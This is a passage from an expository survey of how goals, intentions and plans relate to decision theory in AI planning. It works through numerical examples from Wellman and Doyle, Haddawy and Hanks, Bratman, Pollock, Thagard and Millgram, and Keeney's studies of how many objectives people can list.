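A different description of the same outcomes can change this result. Suppose we replace "out in the rain" with two other features, "wearing a raincoat and not out in the rain" and "not wearing a raincoat and not out in the rain". When she is not out in the rain, putting on the raincoat changes both features, so no two of these outcomes differ only in the raincoat. We can then compare only the outcomes in which she is out in the rain, and there she prefers to wear it. Wearing a raincoat is now a goal, though her preferences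 are the same as before. Wellman and Doyle prove that this problem is general. If some description makes neither a proposition nor its negation a strict goal, then either she is always indifferent to the proposition, or some descriptions make it a strict goal and others make its negation one.

Wellman and Doyle suggest several repairs. The person could make the goal conditional on being out in the rain, or adopt the goal of being either out of the rain or in a raincoat. She could also describe outcomes by whether she is dry, which she cares about more deeply. They credit this last repair to Keeney, who gives similar advice about replacing means with fundamental objectives.

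Goals defined this way leave most conflicts unresolved. They rank one outcome above another only if it satisfies every goal the other does and at least one more, with everything else the same. Ten goals allow 1,024 combinations of success and failure, or 523,776 pairs. The goals rank only about 11% of these pairs, because the rest involve giving up one goal to achieve another. Wellman and Doyle conclude that goals are an inadequate basis for choice unless the agent also says how strongly she prefers each one and how they interact.

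A program can still convert such goals into numbers. McGeachie and Doyle's *Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences* gives algorithms that construct a utility function from "other things equal" preferences, for outcomes described by a finite list of yes-or-no features. But many utility functions fit the same goals. If someone wants a delivery to be both punctual and cheap, we could give punctuality 2 points and cheapness 1, or the other way round. Both scales fit her goals, but the first ranks a punctual, expensive delivery above a late, cheap one, and the second ranks them in the opposite order. A program that picks one of these scales therefore chooses a ranking that her goals don't determine.

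### When a subgoal is not a goal

Planners usually treat the subgoals of a goal as further goals. An invented example shows why this can conflict with Wellman and Doyle's definition. A florist wants to get flowers to a wedding in her van, so someone has to load the flowers and a driver has to turn up. Flowers left in a hot van will wilt, and a driver with nothing to deliver still has to be paid. Her utilities are:

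| | Driver turns up | No driver |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers loaded | 10 | −3 |
| Flowers not loaded | −1 | 0 |

Having both loaded flowers and a driver is a goal, because it is better than all three alternatives. Neither loading the flowers nor the driver's arrival is a goal by itself, because each makes things worse without the other.

The same can happen with alternative ways of reaching a goal. Suppose delivery by van is worth 10, delivery by courier is worth 7, and booking both is worth 5 because she has to pay twice. Sending the flowers by van or courier is a goal, since all three options are better than not sending them. But each method is a disadvantage if the other is already being used, so neither is a goal by itself. Wellman and Doyle prove that a combination of propositions, or a choice between them, can be a goal even when its parts are not. They warn that the and-or search used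 by many planners may therefore produce subgoals that are not goals.

Pure means raise a further difficulty. If the florist's description of outcomes includes whether the flowers arrive, then to test whether paying the courier is a goal, she has to compare outcomes that agree about this. Suppose the flowers arrive in both, but in one she pays the courier and in the other a guest collects them. She prefers the second, because it spares her the cost. Paying the courier therefore fails the test even when she is trying to do it.

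In Kowalski's sense, loading the flowers is still a subgoal, because together with the driver's arrival it would achieve her goal. Kowalski's subgoals are steps in a plan, and the florist has a reason to take one only if she expects the rest of the plan to happen, whereas Wellman and Doyle's goals are features of an outcome that she would welcome whatever else happened. If she treated each subgoal as valuable by itself, she might load the van on a day when she has no driver.

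### Deadlines, partial success and resources

Builders of practical planners often assigned scores to goals, for instance by giving each goal a value for being achieved and subtracting the costs of actions and penalties for falling short. Wellman and Doyle (1992), in *Modular Utility Representation for Decision-Theoretic Planning*, object that such scores usually have no precise meaning, so nobody can tell whether they are coherent or would suit a different problem. They propose treating the score for each feature as a utility function. This makes sense only if the agent's preferences between gambles on that feature do not depend on the levels of the other features, a condition called utility independence.

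Haddawy and Hanks build a utility function for planners on this condition. In its simplest form, an agent with $n$ goals gives the outcome of a plan the utility

$$U = k_1U_1 + k_2U_2 + \dots + k_nU_n + k_RU_R.$$

Each $U_i$ measures how far the outcome satisfies goal $i$. The residual term $U_R$ covers what the plan uses up or produces along the way, such as fuel, money, and wear on equipment. The weights $k$ represent how much of one goal the agent would give up for another, or to save resources. Decision analysts use the same additive formula, but here it includes goals that a planner can work backwards from.

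A goal in this model has two parts, what the agent wants and when she wants it. Haddawy and Hanks describe a goal of delivering four tons of tomatoes within 240 minutes. Later deliveries count for less and less until 280 minutes, after which they are worthless. Partial success can also depend on something other than quantity. In their blocks example, putting a block on a red object has a utility of 1, and putting it on an object of another colour has a utility of 0.7. They also allow maintenance goals, which are goals of keeping something true for a period, such as holding a temperature between 65 and 75 degrees from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. Kowalski uses the same term differently, for standing conditional goals.

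Suppose the florist's flowers are due at 2:00. The value of a delivery falls evenly from 1 at that time to 0 at 4:00, and half the flowers are worth half as much as all of them. Her resource score is 1 if she spends nothing and 0 if she spends £200. Her own van is cheap but has to make two trips, bringing half the flowers at 2:30 and the rest at 3:00. A courier has a 0.9 chance of bringing everything by 2:00 and a 0.1 chance of arriving at 3:00. With a weight of 0.8 for the delivery and 0.2 for resources, the plans compare as follows:

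| Plan | Delivery score | Cost | Resource score | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own van | $0.5 \times 0.75 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.625$ | £40 | 0.8 | $0.50 + 0.16 = 0.66$ |
| Courier | $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.95$ | £160 | 0.2 | $0.76 + 0.04 = 0.80$ |

The courier is better. If she gave the two terms equal weight, the van would score higher, about 0.71 to 0.58. The courier costs £120 more and improves the delivery score by 0.325, so it is worth hiring if she values a complete and punctual delivery at more than about £369.

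A goal alone would be a poor basis for this choice. If her goal were to have all the flowers there by 2:00, the van would have no chance of success, and she would hire the courier even for £10,000. If her goal were to have them there by 4:00, both plans would be certain to succeed, and she would have no reason to prefer either.

Utility independence limits what can count as a separate goal. Haddawy and Hanks give the example of having a truck fuelled and loaded by 7 a.m. Either half is little use without the other, so the modeller has to treat them as parts of a single goal. The same would apply to the florist's driver and her loaded flowers. But two goals can satisfy the condition even if they are hard to achieve together. Someone may want a truck to be clean and at the depot by noon, when the only road there is muddy. Her preferences between degrees of cleanliness may still be the same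 wherever the truck is, because the mud affects only her chances of getting both.

Sometimes the modeller can restore independence by measuring a different quantity. If an agent wants 100 tons of tomatoes and has no use for more, the value of an evening delivery depends on how many tons have already arrived. Haddawy and Hanks therefore count only the tons that don't take the total above 100.

### What the planning programs gained

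This structure lets a planner reject a plan before completing it. Suppose the florist has valued the courier plan at 0.80 and then considers sending the flowers by train. If the first train arrives at 2:45, the delivery score can't be higher than 0.625. Even if the train were free, the plan would be worth at most $0.8 \times 0.625 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.70$. She can rule out every version of it without deciding who would collect the flowers from the station. Some comparisons don't need weights. A toll road that gets her van there no sooner and costs £10 more is a worse choice however much she cares about punctuality.

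Haddawy and Hanks describe two programs that use such shortcuts. PYRRHUS, which Mike Williamson developed with Hanks, assumes that the effects of actions are certain. It builds plans step by step and discards any partial plan whose best possible completion is worse than a plan it already has. Williamson and Hanks tested it on variants of 13 cargo-delivery problems, using search rules they had developed for the simpler task of reaching a goal. The rules generally saved even more time in the search for the best plan, because they quickly led the program to a plan that reached the goal, which it could then use to reject many others.

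When the deadline was so early that every plan would miss it, PYRRHUS found the best plan significantly more easily than a classical planner found any plan that reached the goal. When the deadline was late enough for any minimal plan to meet it, finding the best plan was consistently harder. An early deadline probably helps because it penalises every delay, which makes inferior plans easier to recognise.

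The other program, DRIPS, can handle uncertainty. It starts with a vague plan, such as "make two deliveries", and calculates a range that contains the expected utility of every way of carrying it out. It then makes the plan more specific, which narrows the range, and drops any plan whose highest possible expected utility is below another plan's lowest. In the tomato problem, it had to choose one of two roads to the farm, an open or closed truck, and a mountain or valley road to the warehouse. An open truck would crush a fifth of the tomatoes on the mountain road, and the sun could spoil a tenth on the valley road. DRIPS found the best of 41 plans after calculating expected utilities for only 12. In a medical problem with more than 6,000 plans, it eliminated 89% of them.

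These results support a modest claim, because the designers tested their own programs and a computer could have evaluated all 41 tomato plans. The PYRRHUS tests are better evidence that goals help a planner search, because PYRRHUS used rules written for reaching goals. DRIPS relied on a network of possible plans that people had prepared. Haddawy and Hanks note that this network already excluded many pointless plans, such as driving to the farm and delivering nothing. So DRIPS could choose efficiently among the plans, but people had done much of the work of generating them.

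### Ranking goals without full numbers

Other researchers have tried to do without numerical probabilities and utilities, which people often can't supply. In 1994, Craig Boutilier proposed a logic that ranks possible situations in two ways, by how good they are and by how normal they are. In this logic, "if it rains, ideally I have an umbrella" is true when I have an umbrella in the best situations in which it rains. Both this statement and "if it doesn't rain, ideally I have no umbrella" are true under Kowalski's utilities. The agent's goals are the things she can control that would bring about the best of the situations she considers normal, given what she knows. If she sees dark clouds and expects rain, she acquires the goal of taking an umbrella.

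This method handles conditional goals well, but it ignores how large the probabilities and utilities are. Suppose she considers wet and dry weather equally normal. If she aims for the best normal situation, a dry day without an umbrella, she leaves the umbrella at home. If she is cautious, she compares the worst normal result of each action and takes the umbrella. Boutilier's logic can express either policy, but not the rule that she should take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 10%.

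*Arguing for Decisions* (Bonet and Geffner, 1996) describes a method that ranks the goals themselves. Each goal is something to achieve or avoid, and has a priority. The agent also labels conditions such as rain "likely", "plausible" or "unlikely". In the paper's example, someone is deciding whether to go out for a newspaper. Getting the newspaper has the highest priority, followed by not getting wet and then by not carrying an umbrella. The method first rejects staying at home, because she wouldn't get the newspaper. Rain is plausible, so the method then rejects going without an umbrella, because she might get wet. If rain were unlikely, the method would ignore it, and she would leave the umbrella behind.

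This procedure is quick, and its decisions are easy to explain. Bonet and Geffner say that a goal "justifies" one action over another if the actions tie on every more important goal and differ on this one. Staying dry justifies taking the umbrella rather than leaving it, even though the newspaper is the reason for going out. Ordinary expected utility adds such considerations together and doesn't identify which one decided the choice.

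But an important goal always outweighs any number of less important ones, unless success is unlikely, in which case the goal is ignored. Bonet and Geffner illustrate the problem with a patient who will die without treatment. The only treatment has unpleasant side effects and is unlikely to work. The method treats its success as impossible and recommends doing nothing, to avoid the side effects. Suppose death has a utility of −1,000, the side effects −10, and the treatment a 5% chance of success. The expected utility of treatment is $-950 - 10 = -960$, which is better than −1,000 for doing nothing. Bonet and Geffner accept that their model is no substitute for decision theory. They suggest reconsidering an important decision if a small change in a label would reverse it.

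### Has motivation been added?

These proposals answer part of Kowalski's criticism by giving a planner's goals a precise meaning and making it possible to check whether pursuing them fits the agent's preferences. But Wellman and Doyle regard preferences as fundamental and goals as a useful approximation to them. If the agent's preferences are complete, as the representation theorems assume, a list of her goals adds no information. A planner may still need the list to find good plans in reasonable time, but goals are then an aid to calculation, much as they could be for Poole's agents. On this view, defining goals this way expresses motivation in decision theory's existing terms and adds nothing to the theory.

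It isn't a very accurate translation either. Under Wellman and Doyle's definition, the woman in the raincoat has the goal of a dog without fleas, even if the dog has nothing to do with why she is going out. The florist doesn't have the goal of loading her van, although she may spend an hour doing it. The definition covers whatever someone would welcome, which includes many things that don't motivate what she is doing now and leaves out many steps that she takes on purpose.

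In *Defeasible Decisions* (Loui, 1989), the computer scientist and philosopher Ronald Loui observes that planners save themselves much work by dividing outcomes into successes and failures. Graded utilities remove the clear line between goals and everything else that matters. In his example, he is deciding whether to rent an Alfa Romeo, with a 0.4 chance that his department will pay. Considering only the expense and the pleasure of driving it, he gives the Alfa an expected utility of 3.4, against 2 for an economy car. When he also considers how his chairman will react, the Alfa's expected utility falls to 0.8. The chairman's reaction reverses the decision, even though pleasing him was not the purpose of renting a car. Loui suggests that a planner could still pick out a few strikingly good or bad outcomes and work backwards from them, which would give goals a role in directing attention.

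Wellman and Doyle deliberately leave out another part of motivation. They note that planners use goals to represent both what an agent desires and what she has committed herself to pursuing, but their definition covers only desire. The florist may think the van and the courier would be equally good, and choose the van. She then has a reason to load it and to stop looking for couriers, although her preferences between outcomes have not changed.

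## Making plans and intentions the objects of choice

When the florist settles on the van, she makes a commitment that can't be inferred from her preferences alone. Some philosophers and AI researchers think decision theory overlooks such commitments because it treats each action as a separate choice. In their view, the object of rational choice is a plan. Loading the van is rational because it is part of a plan the florist has good reason to follow, even if it would be pointless by itself.

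### Intentions as partial plans

The philosopher Michael Bratman developed an influential account of such commitments in the 1980s, then worked with two AI researchers to turn it into a design for a reasoning program. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) note that decision theorists weigh alternatives without generating them, while planning researchers generate plans but seldom weigh them. In their design, an agent generates options and weighs them, and her intentions connect the two tasks.

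In this account, an intention is part of a plan that the agent has adopted, as opposed to a recipe she merely knows. Most plans are partial. Someone may decide to buy a book on her way home without deciding which route to take or how to pay. It makes sense to leave these details open because circumstances may change before she gets there, but she has to fill them in eventually, so adopting a partial plan leaves her with a problem to solve. For example, once she has decided to read a certain book today, she has to get a copy, and she can concentrate on whether to go to the library or the bookshop instead of considering everything she might do this afternoon.

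A plan also lets her rule out options without weighing their merits. If she intends to pay for the book in cash, she can rule out a lunch that would use up all her cash. If she has only decided to buy the book, she can still have the lunch, because she could pay for the book by card. Finally, she can make further plans on the assumption that she will do what she has decided to do.

An intention can produce subgoals that recalculating expected utility at each step would not. If the florist picked the van although the courier seemed equally good, a new calculation the next morning, before she has spent anything, would give the same tie and no more reason to phone a driver than to phone the courier firm. Her intention to use the van breaks the tie and makes finding a driver a subgoal.

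The intention also affects whether she should load the van. As before, loaded flowers are worth 10 to her with a driver and −3 without one, a driver with nothing to deliver is worth −1, and having neither is worth 0. If a driver will turn up with probability $q$, loading is worth $10q - 3(1-q) = 13q - 3$ and not loading is worth $-q$, so loading is better only if $q$ is above 3/14, or about 21%. If she regards all her later choices as open, she may doubt that she will ever book a driver, but if she has settled on the van, she can count on doing so. The calculation therefore depends on her intentions. A classical theorist could reply that she only needs to predict her own behaviour and put the prediction into $q$, but that prediction is reliable because she tends to carry out her intentions.

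### When to think again

To play this role, an intention has to resist change. One objection is that the florist would be irrational to stick to her plan to use the van after hearing that the road has flooded, but if she drops the plan whenever a new calculation favours something else, her intention makes no difference to what she does.

Bratman and colleagues try to find a position between these extremes. Their agent normally ignores an option that conflicts with its plans, but certain kinds of discovery override this filter. The agent then weighs the new option against the part of the plan that it threatens, and may still keep the plan. Their example is Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment and has set out to replace the picture tube in a faulty display:

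| What Rosie finds | What it does | Did this pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone turned the contrast down | Thinks again and turns it up | Yes, it saves the cost of a tube |
| The old tube is repairable | Thinks again and repairs it | No, repair is only slightly better and deciding took too long |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Thinks again and replaces it anyway | No, it would have replaced it without thinking |
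| There is a different spare tube, worse than the one it brought | Carries on | Yes |
| The spare is slightly better, and comparing them would be easy | Carries on | No |
| The spare is slightly better, but comparing them would delay important work | Carries on | Yes |

In the last case, Rosie installs the inferior tube, although it would have chosen the other if it had stopped to compare them. But stopping, comparing and switching would together have been worse than carrying on. An intention can therefore affect what an agent does without making the agent irrational, as long as deliberating takes time or effort.

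Suppose, with invented numbers, that thinking again lowers Rosie's utility by 3, leads to a change of plan one time in five, and gains 10 when it does. The average gain is 2, which is less than 3, so Rosie should ignore discoveries of this kind. If another kind of discovery leads to a gain of 40 half the time, the average gain is 20, and the discovery should override the filter. A designer can set such rules in advance, but they will sometimes be wrong. To avoid all mistakes, Rosie would have to know when deliberation would lead to a worthwhile change, and then it might as well make the change without deliberating.

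In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani looks for a rule that an agent could use for many different tasks. He proposes that the agent should reconsider an intention when a conflicting option is valuable enough in some respect that the agent can assess with almost no effort. In his example, you have booked a trip to New York to see a Broadway musical and then learn that one of your favourite artists is playing near Washington. You know at once how much you like the artist, so you can reconsider your trip before working out which one would be better overall. Cariani separates reconsidering the intention from revising the plan, which comes later and only if you change your mind, when you would have to cancel the hotel and sell the theatre tickets.

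This answer to the objection has limits. Cariani accepts that an agent that could deliberate instantly and without effort would not need a filter. The answer also does not justify ignoring a reason the agent has already weighed. Once the florist knows that the flood makes the van useless, keeping to her plan saves her no thought. A classical theorist can therefore accept much of the account and use expected utility to choose habits of reconsideration instead of single actions. Bratman himself has conjectured that an "unrestricted two-tier consequentialism" may suit the design of artificial planners, though he defends a more restricted approach for reflective humans.

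Some philosophers also argue that intentions are combinations of beliefs and desires rather than a separate kind of mental state. Cariani thinks this matters little to someone designing an agent, because intentions play a different role from mere desires whatever they consist of. The florist's intention to use the van may be just a combination of beliefs and desires, but it still seems to give her a subgoal that her desire for a punctual delivery did not.

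### From decision trees to intentions

Bratman's account led to a family of AI systems called belief-desire-intention (BDI) systems. In *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, Rao and Georgeff (2013) connect this approach to ordinary decision analysis. They begin with a decision tree, a diagram of an agent's choices and the chance events that may affect their results.

Their example is Phil, a member of the US House of Representatives. He is sure to keep his seat if he runs for it again, and keeping it is worth 200 to him. He could run for the Senate instead, where winning is worth 300 and losing 100. He could also retire, but he isn't seriously considering it. Before deciding, he may commission a poll on whether voters approve of his switching to the Senate.

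Rao and Georgeff remove the chance events from the tree by making a separate copy of it for each combination of outcomes. Phil may win or lose a Senate race, and the poll result may be yes or no, so there are four copies. Each copy is a possible world with a probability, and only Phil's own choices remain open in it. The worlds he believes possible contain every choice he thinks he has, including retirement. Removing the choices he does not want to pursue leaves his goal worlds, which contain the House and the Senate but not retirement. Keeping only the best of the remaining choices then gives his intention worlds.

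The last step depends on his rule for choosing. If his chance of winning a Senate race is $p$, running is worth $300p + 100(1-p) = 100 + 200p$, which is more than 200 only if $p$ is above one half. In the example, the poll has a 0.42 chance of a yes. Suppose a yes would raise his chance to 0.6 and a no would lower it to 0.3. Running after a yes is worth 220, so the plan of taking the poll and then deciding is worth $0.42 \times 220 + 0.58 \times 200 = 208.4$. Without the poll, his best option is worth 200. If he maximises expected value, he forms a conditional intention to run for the Senate if the poll says yes and for the House if it says no. If he chooses the option with the least bad worst result, he intends to run for the House.

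The translation shows that decision theory and intentions are compatible, but the formal model describes only how deliberation produces intentions. Rao and Georgeff say in prose that intentions also influence deliberation. Phil might have drawn up the tree because he already intended to be rich and famous, and if he had already intended to run for the Senate, the tree would have had no House branch. Rao and Georgeff do not model this influence or when to reconsider, and leave both to later work.

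### Tying a subgoal to its goal

Phil's model doesn't record which intentions he has for the sake of other intentions, so if he gave up on fame, he might still commission the poll. Khan's doctoral thesis in computer science, *Rational Agents* (2018), sets out rules to prevent this. An agent should drop a subgoal when she achieves its parent goal another way, gives it up, or finds that it has become impossible. But she may drop a subgoal and keep its parent, since there may be other ways to achieve the parent.

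Khan's agent has a list of goals in order of priority. When she adopts a subgoal, she adds a new entry just below the parent that contains both. In his example, an agent wants always to be rich, to get a PhD and always to be happy. She decides to work hard in order to be rich, and to be energetic in order to work hard:

| Priority | At first | With both subgoals | After she drops "work hard" |
|---|---|---|---|
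| 1 | be rich | be rich | be rich |
| 2 | get a PhD | be rich and work hard | (empty) |
| 3 | be happy | be rich, work hard and be energetic | (empty) |
| 4 | | get a PhD | get a PhD |
| 5 | | be happy | be happy |

Dropping a goal deletes every entry that includes it. Giving up hard work therefore also removes the subgoal of being energetic, but the agent still wants to be rich. In general, $\psi$ is a subgoal of $\phi$ if there is some level $n$ such that

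$$\phi \text{ is a goal at } n,\ \psi \text{ is not, and } \psi \text{ appears only below } n \text{ and only together with } \phi.$$

This definition keeps the goals in order but does not fully capture what it means to do one thing for the sake of another. It can make hard work a subgoal of getting rich without requiring that hard work make anyone rich. It also prevents a subgoal from serving two unrelated goals. Someone who cycles to work both to keep fit and to save money would have to list cycling under only one of these goals, whereas Keeney's means-ends network could show both.

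Khan also distinguishes two kinds of agent by how firmly they hold their intentions. Suppose someone's first priority is a PhD and her second is a job abroad, and she can't do both. She loses her PhD funding and accepts the job, but then the funding returns. Khan's "optimizing" agent would immediately abandon the job and return to the PhD. The "committed" agent dropped the PhD for good when it became impossible, so she keeps the job. Khan regards the optimizing agent as an ideal that requires constant, demanding deliberation, and bases a programming language on the committed agent. In Rosie's terms, the optimizing agent behaves as if its override were always on, while the committed agent has no override. Khan suggests a hybrid that would be strongly committed to its intentions and reconsider them only under suitable conditions.

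### Why there may be no best plan

Classical decision theory, as the philosopher John Pollock summarizes it, starts with a given set of actions. In *Against Optimality*, he objects more radically that agents can't sensibly choose actions one at a time, and that replacing actions with plans in the usual formula doesn't solve the problem.

He imagines an agent with a one-ton truck that has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver. The truck can hold both, but the weight may damage its springs. Suppose delivering the gold is worth 10 and the silver 6, each trip subtracts 1, and the risk of damage subtracts 4 on average. Taking only the gold is then worth 9, only the silver 5, and both at once 11. An agent that compared these three actions would overload the truck. But if there is time for two trips, taking the gold on one and the silver on the other is worth 14. Taking the gold alone is a good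 choice only as part of that plan.

Comparing the expected values of plans, the obvious remedy, fails because someone can nearly always improve a plan by adding an unrelated errand. In Pollock's counterexample, an office robot has to deliver a copy of a document to either of two offices. Delivering it to the first is worth 5 and to the second 4, because the second is further away, so the first plan seems better. But going to the second office and then recharging the battery, which is worth another 3, has a total value of 7. The robot still has to choose between the two plans, since only one office needs a copy. Going to the first office and then recharging is worth 8, but adding another useful errand to a trip to the second could beat that as well. For any plan there is a rival with a higher expected value, so an agent that could adopt only the best plan could never adopt one.

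Pollock argues that a ban on such mixtures of unrelated errands would also rule out the two-trip plan for the gold and silver, which is the right choice. Another solution is to compare only plans that cover the rest of the agent's existence, since they leave no room for additions. Savage considered this idea and rejected it because the world is too complex. Pollock calculates that an agent that noticed only 300 yes-or-no features of its surroundings would need instructions for $2^{300}$ situations, or about $10^{90}$, which is more than his estimate of the number of elementary particles in the universe.

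People can often find a good limited plan even when they can't work out a complete one. In another of Pollock's examples, there are 300 blocks on a table, each with its own button. Pressing a button costs \$2 and makes a robot arm try to remove the block, and you earn \$100 if it succeeds. Half the blocks are greasy. The arm always succeeds with a clean block but only one time in ten with a greasy one. You have 300 chances to press a button, and may pay \$1 between presses to look at the table. Pollock reports that everyone he asked quickly found the best plan, which is to press each button once and never look. Each press earns $0.55 \times 100 - 2 = 53$ dollars on average, while pressing again after a failure would earn only 8. A complete plan would have to cover more than $10^{700}$ states of knowledge, and none of the planning programs that Pollock had surveyed a few years earlier could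 solve the problem.

### Improving a master plan

Pollock proposes that an agent should keep improving the plans it already has. He calls the combination of all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out its master plan. Unlike a plan for the rest of its existence, the master plan covers only the situations that those plans mention. If $M$ is the master plan and $C$ is a possible change to it, the marginal expected value of the change is

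$$MEV(C, M) = EV(M \text{ with the change } C) - EV(M).$$

The agent should make the change if this is positive. A change may add several plans and remove others.

Suppose the truck's master plan is to take the gold and silver together, worth 11, and to buy fuel at a nearby station, worth 3 after subtracting the price, for a total of 14. The agent then thinks of making two trips instead. Adding them to the existing plan would be pointless, so it replaces the single trip with the two, which raises the total to 17. Next it hears of a station where fuel costs 1 less. Visiting both stations would be a waste because the tank would already be full after the first, but switching to the cheaper station raises the total to 18.

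The second change might also affect the rest of the plan. If the detour to the cheaper station left no time to deliver the silver, the agent would save 1 on fuel but lose 5, so it should keep the original station. Pollock thinks an agent can usually assume that a new plan won't interfere with its others unless it has reason to expect otherwise. Without this assumption, he says, someone would have to replan their whole life to make a sandwich. The agent can still look for conflicts afterward and repair them, for instance by reordering its errands.

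This differs from satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's idea of accepting any option that is good enough. A satisficer who was content with the first fuel station would ignore the cheaper one. Pollock's agent accepts the first station provisionally, because it is better than nothing, and switches when it finds a better one. It never finishes planning, because there is no final best plan to look for.

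Pollock's rule keeps the basic calculation of classical decision theory, although he presents it as a replacement for that theory. The robot ran into difficulty because it compared one errand with two. If it compares the offices while keeping the rest of its plan fixed, the first office is better by 5 to 4 without recharging and by 8 to 7 with it. An agent makes this comparison when it calculates marginal expected value, using the same probabilities and utilities as the classical theory. Pollock changes what the agent compares and no longer requires it to find the best option.

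Pollock also gives goals a role, though one "of only instrumental value", in the search for plans. An agent can't examine plans at random, so it picks out valuable states of affairs as goals and works backwards from them. Some goals come from more general desires. For example, a planetary rover that sees a sandstorm coming should adopt the goal of finding shelter. Pollock argues that this can't be part of a permanent goal of never being caught in a sandstorm, because after one failure the permanent goal would be impossible to achieve and the rover would have no reason to avoid the next storm. The general desire is instead a disposition to form new goals, much like Kowalski's maintenance goals.

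An agent may even plan for a goal it doesn't yet have. Someone walking through tiger country may sensibly carry a gun before there is any tiger to escape from. Pollock would discount the value of the future goal by the probability that it will arise. If escaping a tiger would be worth 1,000 and there is a 2% chance of meeting one, a gun that was sure to work would be worth carrying as long as the disutility of carrying it was less than 20.

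### Accepting goals and actions together

Pollock's agent can add and remove goals, but it judges the results by utilities it already has. The philosophers Paul Thagard and Elijah Millgram proposed a theory in which deliberation can also change how much a goal matters. They call decision-making "inference to the best plan", by analogy with inference to the best explanation. In inference to the best explanation, scientists accept the hypotheses that best fit each other and the evidence. Similarly, a person deciding what to do accepts some actions and goals and rejects others, according to how well they all fit together.

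Their theory has six principles:

1. Coherence is symmetrical. If an action coheres with a goal, the goal coheres with the action.
2. Actions that together help to achieve a goal cohere with it and with each other, but less strongly if the goal requires many of them.
3. Actions or goals that are hard to combine are incoherent, and strongly so if they are impossible to combine.
4. Some goals are desirable for reasons other than coherence, such as biological needs.
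5. How well an action serves a goal can depend on factual beliefs, which themselves have to cohere.
6. People decide by assessing the overall coherence of a set of actions and goals.

Thagard and Millgram wrote a computer program, DECO, that applies these principles using a network in which each action or goal is a unit. Units that cohere excite each other, and incompatible units inhibit each other. Another unit, which is always active, excites the goals that are desirable in themselves. The program repeatedly updates the activation of all the units until their levels settle between −1 and 1. It then accepts the actions and goals that end up above 0 and rejects those below.

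Thagard and Millgram's example is Howard, a decision theorist with a job offer from another university. He wants to advance science and to keep himself and his family happy. Moving would bring prestige, a higher salary, excitement and a better intellectual environment, while staying would be more comfortable. DECO chose the move, and Howard's own comfort ended up with much less support than his other goals because it conflicted with excitement. When they treated comfort as desirable in itself, DECO chose to stay.

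A simplified version shows how revising a goal can settle a decision. Suppose Howard has two basic goals, happiness and science, and two lesser ones, comfort and excitement. Each basic goal he accepts scores 1. Five pairs cohere: comfort with happiness, excitement with happiness, excitement with science, moving with excitement, and staying with comfort. Each of these pairs scores 1 if he accepts both or rejects both. Moving and staying are incompatible, so accepting exactly one of them scores 1. Comfort and excitement are hard to combine but not incompatible, so accepting exactly one scores 0.5.

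| What Howard accepts, besides happiness and science | Coherence |
|---|---|
| Move, comfort, excitement | 7 |
| Stay, comfort, excitement | 7 |
| Move, excitement | 7.5 |
| Stay, comfort | 6.5 |

If he keeps all his goals, moving and staying are equally coherent. If he is willing to give one up, the best combination is to move and stop caring about comfort. An ordinary expected-utility calculation would instead keep his desire for comfort fixed and count the loss of comfort against moving.

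People sometimes adjust their goals to fit their existing activities and interests, instead of starting with a fixed goal and searching for a means to it. Someone who already runs every day may adopt the goal of running a marathon. An academic torn between teaching and research may decide to write a book based on one of her courses, because the book would serve both.

The theory also makes it easy to rationalise. In the table, Howard gains a point by rejecting comfort along with staying, much as the fox in the fable decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour. The fourth principle limits this, because goals that are desirable in themselves have independent support, but someone has to decide which goals those are. The network also doesn't represent probabilities separately. It uses the strength of a link to represent both a small chance of a great benefit and the certainty of a small one.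 Thagard and Millgram admitted that they were still far from providing a genuine alternative to classical theory.

### Where new goals come from

DECO can reject a goal only after someone has entered it. Thomason (2016), in *The Formalization of Practical Reasoning*, argues that forming goals is part of practical reasoning, which he defines broadly as reasoning about what to do. He adds that framing a decision problem, which decision theorists usually assume has already been done, also requires reasoning that can go well or badly.

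Thomason's example is a hiker who has forgotten her rain gear. She thinks it is going to rain, and that if it does she will get wet and stay wet unless she goes home. She doesn't want to stay wet, and she doesn't want to go home. Thomason calls these immediate desires, and distinguishes them from what she wants all things considered. She can't act on both, and it would be wishful thinking to escape the conflict by deciding that it won't rain. If she concludes that on the whole she would rather go home, going home becomes a goal, and she can start to plan her route. Her reasoning has produced a goal that a planning program would need to be given at the start.

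In *Towards a formalization of the formation and practicalization of goals*, Wassel and Thomason describe three steps from desire to intention. The agent forms a provisional goal from a desire and a perceived opportunity, plans ways to achieve it, and then decides whether any of these plans is worth adopting. They represent a desire as a rule that holds unless a stronger motive overrides it, such as "if I am hungry, eating soon is desirable".

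Wassel and Thomason give the example of a traveller who unpacks at a hotel and finds that he has forgotten his toothpaste. He wants to brush his teeth at bedtime, so he now wants toothpaste, but he doesn't know where to buy any and has no time to find out. Later he passes a drugstore on his way to an appointment and goes in. Ordinary goal reduction doesn't explain this well. In the standard BDI model, an agent adopts subgoals as part of a complete plan, and the traveller's plan had failed because he didn't know where to find a shop. Wassel and Thomason suggest that the failed plan left him with a further desire, to know where a drugstore was. Seeing one satisfied that desire, so he could complete the plan.

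Their method still needs a ranking of motives, and it handles compromise badly. They describe a dieter equally drawn to eating cheesecake and to keeping to his diet. A low-calorie dessert might be a sensible solution, but he has no prior desire for one. Their logic allows only two conclusions, to eat the cheesecake or to keep to the diet, and it can't derive the low-calorie dessert from the two desires that make it attractive.

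## Whether starting from goals leads to better decisions

Wassel and Thomason's logic could not derive the low-calorie dessert, but a dieter who asked himself what he wanted from dessert might think of it at once. In advising people to begin with values, Keeney assumes that attending to their goals often leads them to better alternatives and better choices. Experimenters have mostly tested the early steps, by counting the objectives and alternatives people can list with and without help.

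### How many of their own objectives people can list

In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) describe three studies in which they asked business students to write down every objective that mattered to them in an important decision. The students then saw a master list of about 30 objectives, ticked the ones that mattered to them, and marked which of those matched something they had already written. The ticked objectives without a match were the ones they had missed.

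| Decision | Students | Objectives ticked | Already written | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an MBA programme (full-time students) | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Choosing an MBA programme (weekend students) | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Choosing a summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

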